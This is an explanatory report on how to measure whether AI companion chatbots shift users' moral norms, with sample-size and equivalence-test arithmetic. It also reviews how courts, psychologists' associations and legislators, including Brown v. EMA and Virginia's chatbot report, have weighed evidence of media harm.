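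This calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) offers some support from medicine. Across 52 populations in 32 countries, average blood pressure had a correlation of 0.85 with the prevalence of hypertension, and average alcohol intake had a correlation of 0.97 with the prevalence of heavy drinking. Rose and Day concluded that such distributions move up and down as a whole. But heavy drinkers themselves raise the average intake, which accounts for part of the alcohol correlation, and nobody has shown that moral norms also shift as a whole.

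The calculation also assumes that the scale predicts conduct. If a shift in tolerance changes conduct by only 0.3 times as much, a shift of 0.10 in tolerance moves conduct by 0.03, and the number of extra people beyond a similar threshold for conduct falls from about 6,000 to about 1,700. Researchers who quote the larger number need evidence that answers on their scale predict what people do.

### Whether the shift keeps growing

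Researchers can apply the earlier model of repeated conversations, in which part of the accumulated shift fades before the next one, to weeks of use:

x(next week) = k × x(this week) + s

Here x is the total shift so far, s is the push from a week of chatbot use, and k is the fraction that survives. With a weekly push of 0.02 standard deviations, two values of k give very different results:

| Weeks of use | Total shift if k = 0.9 | Total shift if k = 1 |
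|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 26 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 52 | 0.20 | 1.04 |

With k = 0.9 the shift levels off at 0.20, while with k = 1 it keeps growing. After four weeks, about the length of most chatbot trials so far, the shifts are 0.07 and 0.08, a difference too small for any of those trials to have detected. After a year, the shift with k = 1 is five times as large.

Only repeated measurement can show which is closer to the truth, and researchers would need at least three or four rounds over the year to see whether the rate of change varies. They should also expect the chatbot's influence to change over time, as the appeal of warm chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

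### How many people a study needs

A study's statistical power is its chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample:

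| Effect (d) | People per group | With a baseline measure correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 |

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group, so it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations. For r = 0.05, Funder and Ozer give a total sample of 1,500 people. With that many people, an estimate of exactly 0.05 would be only just statistically significant, so a study would miss a real effect of that size about half the time.

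The last column shows how much researchers can save by asking the same questions before the trial. Some people are more tolerant than others to begin with, and adjusting for their first answers removes much of that variation:

remaining variation = 1 − 0.7² = 0.51

The trial then needs about half as many people, but the saving shrinks as the correlation between people's first and last answers weakens over time. If the correlation falls to 0.5, as it did for aggression over six months in Greitemeyer's survey, the trial needs only a quarter fewer people.

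Dropout increases the number of people a study must recruit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and, about a year later, got answers from 439 of them, or 37 per cent. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. At that rate of return, a year-long trial that needs 800 people per group at the end has to start with about 2,160 per group. The researchers used a statistical correction for the kinds of people who didn't return, but no correction can establish for certain what the missing people would have answered.

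Eighty per cent power is also a low standard for estimating the size of an effect. In *Better Accuracy for Better Science*, Davis-Stober et al. (2023) imagine a laboratory whose faulty software randomly swaps the labels of the treatment and control groups, so that a coin flip decides whether a drug seems to help or harm. With 45 people per group and a true effect of 0.15, a laboratory with working software produces estimates only 1.5 times as accurate as the faulty laboratory's. Davis-Stober et al. want researchers to be confident that their estimates are at least three times as accurate as the faulty laboratory's, which takes more than 92 per cent power. For d = 0.10, that means nearly 2,300 people per group.

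These samples are large by the standards of psychology, but a company with a million users could recruit any of them in an afternoon if enough users agreed to answer the questions.

### When a few people change a lot

If 2 per cent of users became one standard deviation more tolerant of coercion and the other 98 per cent didn't change, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect that (15.7 / 0.02²). Counting the people more than two standard deviations above the original average would take more people, about 50,000 per group.

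Such unevenness also means that two chatbots with the same average effect could do very different amounts of harm. If a tenth of users, spread evenly across the scale, shift by a full standard deviation, the average still moves by 0.10 standard deviations. But the share beyond the threshold rises to 3.63 per cent, an increase of about 13,600 people per million users. That is more than twice the increase if everyone had shifted by 0.10.

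Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend planning a study around how much the effect varies between people. Researchers start with the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended, then halve that number because the treatment will work less well on others. They reduce it again to account for people the treatment doesn't affect at all, by default half of the sample. If a chatbot shifts a fully responsive user by 0.4 standard deviations, researchers should plan to detect an average shift of 0.1, which requires 16 times as many people as detecting a shift of 0.4.

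#### Planned subgroups

A trial could be much smaller if it studied the people most likely to change. If all the susceptible users were among the 10 per cent who already seek out violent role-play, one in five of that group would shift by a full standard deviation, and the group's average would move by 0.2 standard deviations. A trial that recruited only from this group would need 393 people per arm instead of 39,000.

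Researchers have to name the subgroup in advance and define it by what people did before the trial. The assigned chatbot could affect who later takes up violent role-play, so comparing only those people would undo the randomisation.

A subgroup comparison added to an ordinary trial as an afterthought seldom has enough participants. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, the difference between subgroups is half as large as the main effect and has twice the standard error, so detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect. If 3,140 participants are enough to detect an overall effect of 0.10, detecting that difference would take about 50,000. It is cheaper to recruit the high-risk users deliberately, though the result then applies only to them.

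#### Starting from the harm

For rare and serious conduct, even a well-chosen subgroup may be too small to detect an effect. A case-control study instead starts with people who have engaged in the conduct (the cases) and compares their past exposure to chatbots with that of similar people who have not (the controls).

Suppose one man in a thousand receives a court order for abusing a partner each year, and 5 per cent of the rest have used a chatbot for violent role-play. If such role-play doubled the risk, a study that followed men for a year would need about 23,500 who do it and as many who don't to detect the effect. A case-control study could detect it with about 510 cases and 510 controls, because every case is a man who has received a court order.

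A case-control study doesn't randomise who uses violent role-play, so a higher rate among the cases could arise only because violent men choose it. Researchers can match cases and controls on earlier violence and use chat logs to check that the role-play came before the first offence. Logs also make the study less dependent on what the men report, since a man may misremember his chats, and one facing a judge may hide them or blame the chatbot for what he did. A link that survived these checks would justify a closer look if it was strong, but differences that the matching missed could easily produce a weak one.

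### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, though researchers often write as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the only basis for the claim was a non-significant result.

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some limit. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say d = 0.10, and then test whether the data rule out anything above 0.10 and anything below −0.10. In practice, the 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie entirely between the two limits. Together with the usual test against zero, this gives four possible results:

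| Does the result differ from zero? | Does it rule out effects beyond the limits? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| Yes | No | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| No | No | The study cannot tell |

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which sample size alone changes the conclusion. Two groups differ in mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers have decided that any difference under half a point is trivial. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive, but with 200 per group and the same averages, the study shows that the difference is both real and trivial.

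The test gives mixed results when applied to the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The sycophantic chatbot's estimated effect on people's willingness to admit they might be wrong was 0.01, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.14. That rules out effects of 0.15 but not of 0.10. For feeling understood by other people, the estimate was −0.08 and the interval reaches about −0.21, which does not rule out even an effect of −0.15.

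If the true effect is zero, a trial needs 1,713 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out effects of 0.10 in both directions, according to Lakens. A team that wanted to rule out only harm would need about 1,240 per group, but it could not then tell whether the chatbot had improved anyone's norms.

#### Who chooses the limit

A study's conclusion depends on the limit it sets for the smallest effect that matters. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues set this at a standardised coefficient of 0.10, based on earlier work on technology and well-being, and had enough people to detect about 0.08. That is good practice, but a convention from well-being research gives no particular reason to use the same limit for contempt for women. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a limit use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This is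 practical for a laboratory but unsuitable for a safety claim, because a company could run a small trial, set a generous limit and announce that its chatbot had passed.

Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow have since moved closer to their critics' view of benchmarks. According to Pangea Lab's *"Hot Paper" Spotlight*, they proposed in 2024 that researchers either set benchmarks to suit the context or abandon them. For chatbots, researchers could base the benchmark on the number of people affected. If a regulator decided that 2,800 more people per million beyond the threshold would be too many, the limit would be a shift of 0.05, assuming that everyone shifts equally. Ruling out an effect that small would take about 6,850 people per group, or about 3,500 with a good baseline measure.

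## How much proof law and policy have asked for

A regulator who has chosen a limit still has to decide how sure to be before acting. One simple approach is to act if:

probability that the critics are right × harm the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

Suppose a chatbot that agrees with contempt for women would do 100 units of harm if its critics are right. A ban that prevents all of it, but does 60 units of harm by depriving users of company and free expression, makes sense only if the critics are more than 60 per cent likely to be right. A new default setting that prevents half the harm and does 5 units of its own makes sense if they are more than 10 per cent likely to be right. A warning does even less harm, but Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that their warning barely changed how users responded. If a warning does 1 unit of harm and prevents 2, the critics have to be more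 than 50 per cent likely to be right, so a measure that does little harm can need almost as much evidence as a ban.

The question for researchers also changes with the decision:

| Decision | What evidence about norms would have to show |
|---|---|
| Ban some content | The content changes norms for the worse, and nothing milder would prevent it |
| Require a warning | The warning is accurate and users act on it |
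| Require a design change | Users of the new design end up with better norms than users of the old one |
| Award damages | The chatbot probably harmed this particular person |

### The California games law

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest", offended community standards and lacked serious value for minors. The industry sued before the state could enforce it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

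Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that video games are speech. California's law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which meant the state needed a compelling reason for the restriction and a law narrowly drawn to serve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between games and harm, but asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction, based on competing studies, that one existed. Scalia refused, writing that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

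California relied mainly on research by Craig Anderson and a few other psychologists. Scalia objected that nearly all of it was correlational, but that criticism didn't apply to the experiments, which assigned games at random. His objection to what the experiments measured was stronger, since they showed only that children made louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game, or completed "explo_e" as "explode" instead of "explore".

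Even if the effects were real, they were not unique to video games. Anderson had testified that they were about the same size as the effects of television violence, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons had them too. California did not restrict cartoons, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the games. Scalia took these exceptions as a sign that the state might simply dislike the games.

A US law against misogynist chatbots could fail in the same way if it did not restrict equally misogynist videos and novels. Defending it would require studies that compare chatbots with other media, for example by randomly assigning adults to act out a story with a chatbot, read it or watch it. Comparing chatbot users only with people given no story would not address the Court's objection.

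Even a perfect study might not be enough to justify a ban in the United States. Scalia listed the encouragement of anti-Semitism among the problems that government may not solve by restricting speech, and said the Court had no business judging whether games "harm their moral development". A chatbot that persuades a man to despise women has done something protected speech is allowed to do. In an earlier case, the Court had also refused to let legislatures remove protection from a type of speech by weighing its value against its social costs, so the arithmetic above cannot justify such a ban.

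#### The other opinions

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck down the law only because it was too vague. He thought the majority had assumed too quickly that playing a killer is like reading about one, and warned that the evidence it demanded "may not be realistically obtainable".

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented without relying on research about effects. He argued that freedom of speech, as Americans understood it when they adopted the First Amendment, did not include a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

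Justice Stephen Breyer also dissented. He and Scalia disagreed largely about which side should lose when the science is unsettled. Breyer applied strict scrutiny but would have deferred to the legislature. He listed studies on both sides and admitted that, like most judges, he lacked the expertise to say who was right, so he relied on professional associations that had found a significant risk. Scalia replied that a judge who cannot tell whether the studies are right cannot find that the state has met its burden.

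Breyer also pointed to an anomaly. In 1968 the Court had let New York ban the sale of sexual magazines to minors because the legislature's belief in harm "was not irrational". A state may therefore need much less proof to keep a 15-year-old from sexual chats than from misogynist ones.

### What the psychologists' association said

One of the associations Breyer cited, the American Psychological Association (APA), said in a 2005 resolution that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings and make players less helpful. The APA replaced that resolution in 2015. Its task force again found a consistent link with aggression, but not enough evidence to say whether the link extended to criminal violence, according to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015).

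The Supreme Court decided only that California's evidence of a link between violent games and aggression failed a demanding legal test. *American Psychological Association affirms link between violent games and aggression* (2015) reports that the industry's trade body nevertheless said in response that the Court had already dismissed the link.

In 2020 the APA said there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour. It still held that the games had an effect on milder aggression, which the 2020 report called "consistent and, on average, small", as quoted by Gamepur. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*, the APA had reviewed its position because journalists and policymakers were citing the 2015 resolution as proof that games cause mass shootings. The same article describes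 the APA as holding that there is no causal link, which is a much stronger claim than that the evidence is insufficient.

Scholars objected from both sides. Critics had difficulty reproducing the 2015 meta-analysis because it included some studies without apparent relevant data and left out many others. Their own analysis found a negligible link with aggressive behaviour but a stronger one with desensitisation, which is closer to normalisation. They suspected, though, that weak methods had inflated the effects. A committee of the APA's own media psychology division (Division 46) wrote that even the link with minor aggression was open to reasonable debate, and advised against blaming games for violence. By contrast, *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the 2020 statement reasonable when read carefully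 but argues that such pronouncements can muddle public understanding.

Professional bodies could avoid some of this confusion by saying whether their statements about chatbots concern attitudes, perceived norms, rudeness or violence.

### New offences for chatbots

McGlynn and colleagues propose that the British government create an offence of dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot. It would apply to a company or person who releases a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it to dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, which are crimes even if nobody gets hurt, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a chatbot had changed anyone.

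They would still have to show that the chatbot was dangerous. Crash records show that some kinds of driving are dangerous, but McGlynn and colleagues' evidence of normalisation is mainly examples of what chatbots say. Their example of a dangerous chatbot is one whose content risks serious physical or psychological harm to users. A chatbot that encourages suicide fits that description, but a man who has become more contemptuous of women has not necessarily suffered psychological harm himself.

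McGlynn and colleagues also want the government to review the criminal law on role-play of rape, incest and child sexual abuse, partly because the role-play may normalise abuse and let users rehearse it. This proposal depends more on claims about effects, and the evidence for those claims is weak. Lawmakers could restrict some of this material on other grounds, as existing obscenity law does. McGlynn and colleagues note that sending grossly offensive messages over a public network is already an offence, even if nobody receives them, though they think prosecutions are unlikely.

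### Virginia's case for acting early

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science studied chatbots after the state legislature sent it two bills. Its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional or social harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because voluntary promises by social media companies did little to prevent harm.

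JCOTS wants rules to target design instead of content. By default, chatbots would be less sycophantic and less humanlike and would not engage in sexual or romantic conversation, though adults with accounts could choose otherwise. Companies would have to remind users to take a break every two hours and make it easy to leave a chat. They would also file risk assessments and report harmful incidents, and JCOTS would review the resulting data after a year.

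Design rules suit the available evidence better than content bans do, since researchers can randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot. The proposed review is weaker because it relies on incident reports, which have no control group and would rise if users became better at reporting, even if chatbots became safer. Normalisation would also go largely unreported, because a user who has come to find contempt for women acceptable is unlikely to report it. The legislature could require companies to introduce each new default to a random half of adult users first, and could fund a survey of both halves.

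### What the laws and lawsuits rest on

In the first seven months of 2026, 16 US states enacted chatbot laws. Most proposals would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, refer suicidal users to help and avoid posing as licensed professionals, with stricter limits on sexual content for minors. None of the state laws, federal bills or court cases described by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) is based on a change in users' moral norms.

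One of the Virginia bills comes closest to addressing moral norms, since it would bar minors from companions capable of encouraging violence. But a content audit could establish whether a chatbot can do that, without any study of users. In Congress, the proposed SAFE BOTs Act would fund a four-year study of chatbots and minors that covers mental health but not moral norms.

In their lawsuits, Kentucky accuses Character.AI of using deceptive and addictive design to hook minors, Pennsylvania objects to a character that posed as a psychiatrist, and Florida says OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's expertise. Private suits against Character.AI also allege sexual content and weak safeguards, according to KEYT.

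The best-known private case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, some of them sexual. PhoneArena reports that a federal judge rejected a free speech argument for dismissing the case. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. AEI notes that other suits are continuing, including seven that one law firm filed against OpenAI in California.

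In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Futrelle's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (2026) argues that the verdict clears the way for suits over companion chatbots, which also depend on keeping users engaged.

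A suit over changed norms would be much harder to win. American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example, a small shift in everyone's tolerance of coercion raised the share of people beyond a dangerous threshold from 2.28 to 2.87 per cent. The chance that any one of those people is there because of the chatbot is:

(2.87 − 2.28) / 2.87 ≈ 21 per cent

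Such an increase might alarm a regulator, but a woman whom one of these people abused could not win on these figures alone, because the chatbot would have to more than double the share. Chat logs could strengthen her case, for instance if they showed that the chatbot had urged the man on.

### Acting before the effects are clear

Supporters of precaution argue that waiting can also do harm. In the trial on X, users' views did not move back when researchers turned the algorithm off. If chatbots cause similarly lasting shifts in norms, a law passed after ten years of research may come too late to undo them.

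JCOTS cites a report to the British government which argued that documented harm to individuals has often been enough to justify regulating unsafe products. This argument works better for suicide than for norms, because investigators can examine a death, whereas a small rise in contempt across a million men produces no identifiable case. Precaution about norms therefore has to rest on a plausible mechanism and the difficulty of reversing the damage, which is enough to justify an easy change of default but not a ban.

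Restrictions can also be slow to reverse. The Supreme Court allowed broad censorship of films in 1915 and did not change its position until 1952.

### A wrong that needs no victim to change

In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich argue that AI girlfriends wrong women even if no user becomes more sexist. They compare the systems to racist propaganda, which is unjust to the people it caricatures whether or not anyone acts on it.

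An AI girlfriend never rejects the user or loses interest, and he can set her personality with a slider. Holdier and Weirich say this design presents a romantic partner as a replaceable product that exists for the user, belongs to him and has no will of its own. They draw on the philosophy of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying something. A referee makes a player offside by calling it, and a parent changes what a child may do by setting a bedtime. In the same way, they argue, these systems rank women as beings without agency and give users permission to treat them accordingly.

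Holdier and Weirich argue that AI girlfriends could gain authority by dominating the market, through the backing of large technology companies, or because users accept their message without challenging it. Without authority, the systems would be like a fan who shouts "offside" from the stands, which changes nothing. These claims about authority are partly factual, and Holdier and Weirich concede that the systems might not license anything if people generally treated them as a game. Their argument therefore requires evidence about how people understand the systems, which surveys of perceived norms could help provide, but it doesn't require evidence that users become more sexist.

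Holdier and Weirich want to treat chatbots as speakers so that rules on hate speech apply to them. That could help a platform that bans degrading content from its advertisements. But in American courts, showing that a chatbot's output is speech would also bring it closer to the protection that defeated California's law.

They favour research into effects but doubt that it can give a clear answer, because the systems may attract men who are already misogynist. This is a good objection to surveys but applies much less to randomised trials.

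### Old alarms and lost benefits

Scalia's opinion lists earlier scares over dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books, television and song lyrics. Some were explicitly about morals. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told senators in 1954 that Superman comics were "particularly injurious to the ethical development of children". His campaign persuaded New York's legislature to pass a bill banning the sale of certain comics to minors, but the governor vetoed it.

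This history is a good reason to be sceptical of the next alarm, but it doesn't show that every earlier one was false, since nobody tested most of them well. Mistaken alarms do damage beyond censorship. The APA's president warned in 2020 that when politicians blame video games for a mass shooting, they draw attention away from other causes.

Restrictions could also deprive users of benefits. JCOTS cites small, short studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety, and a survey in which nearly 40 per cent of teenagers who used AI companions said they had practised social skills with them and then used those skills in real life. Such reports are no better as evidence than users' reports of harm. Still, a ban on companions for minors would stop a shy 16-year-old from rehearsing an apology with a chatbot before making it to a friend, while a rule that only made the chatbot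 less flattering might not.
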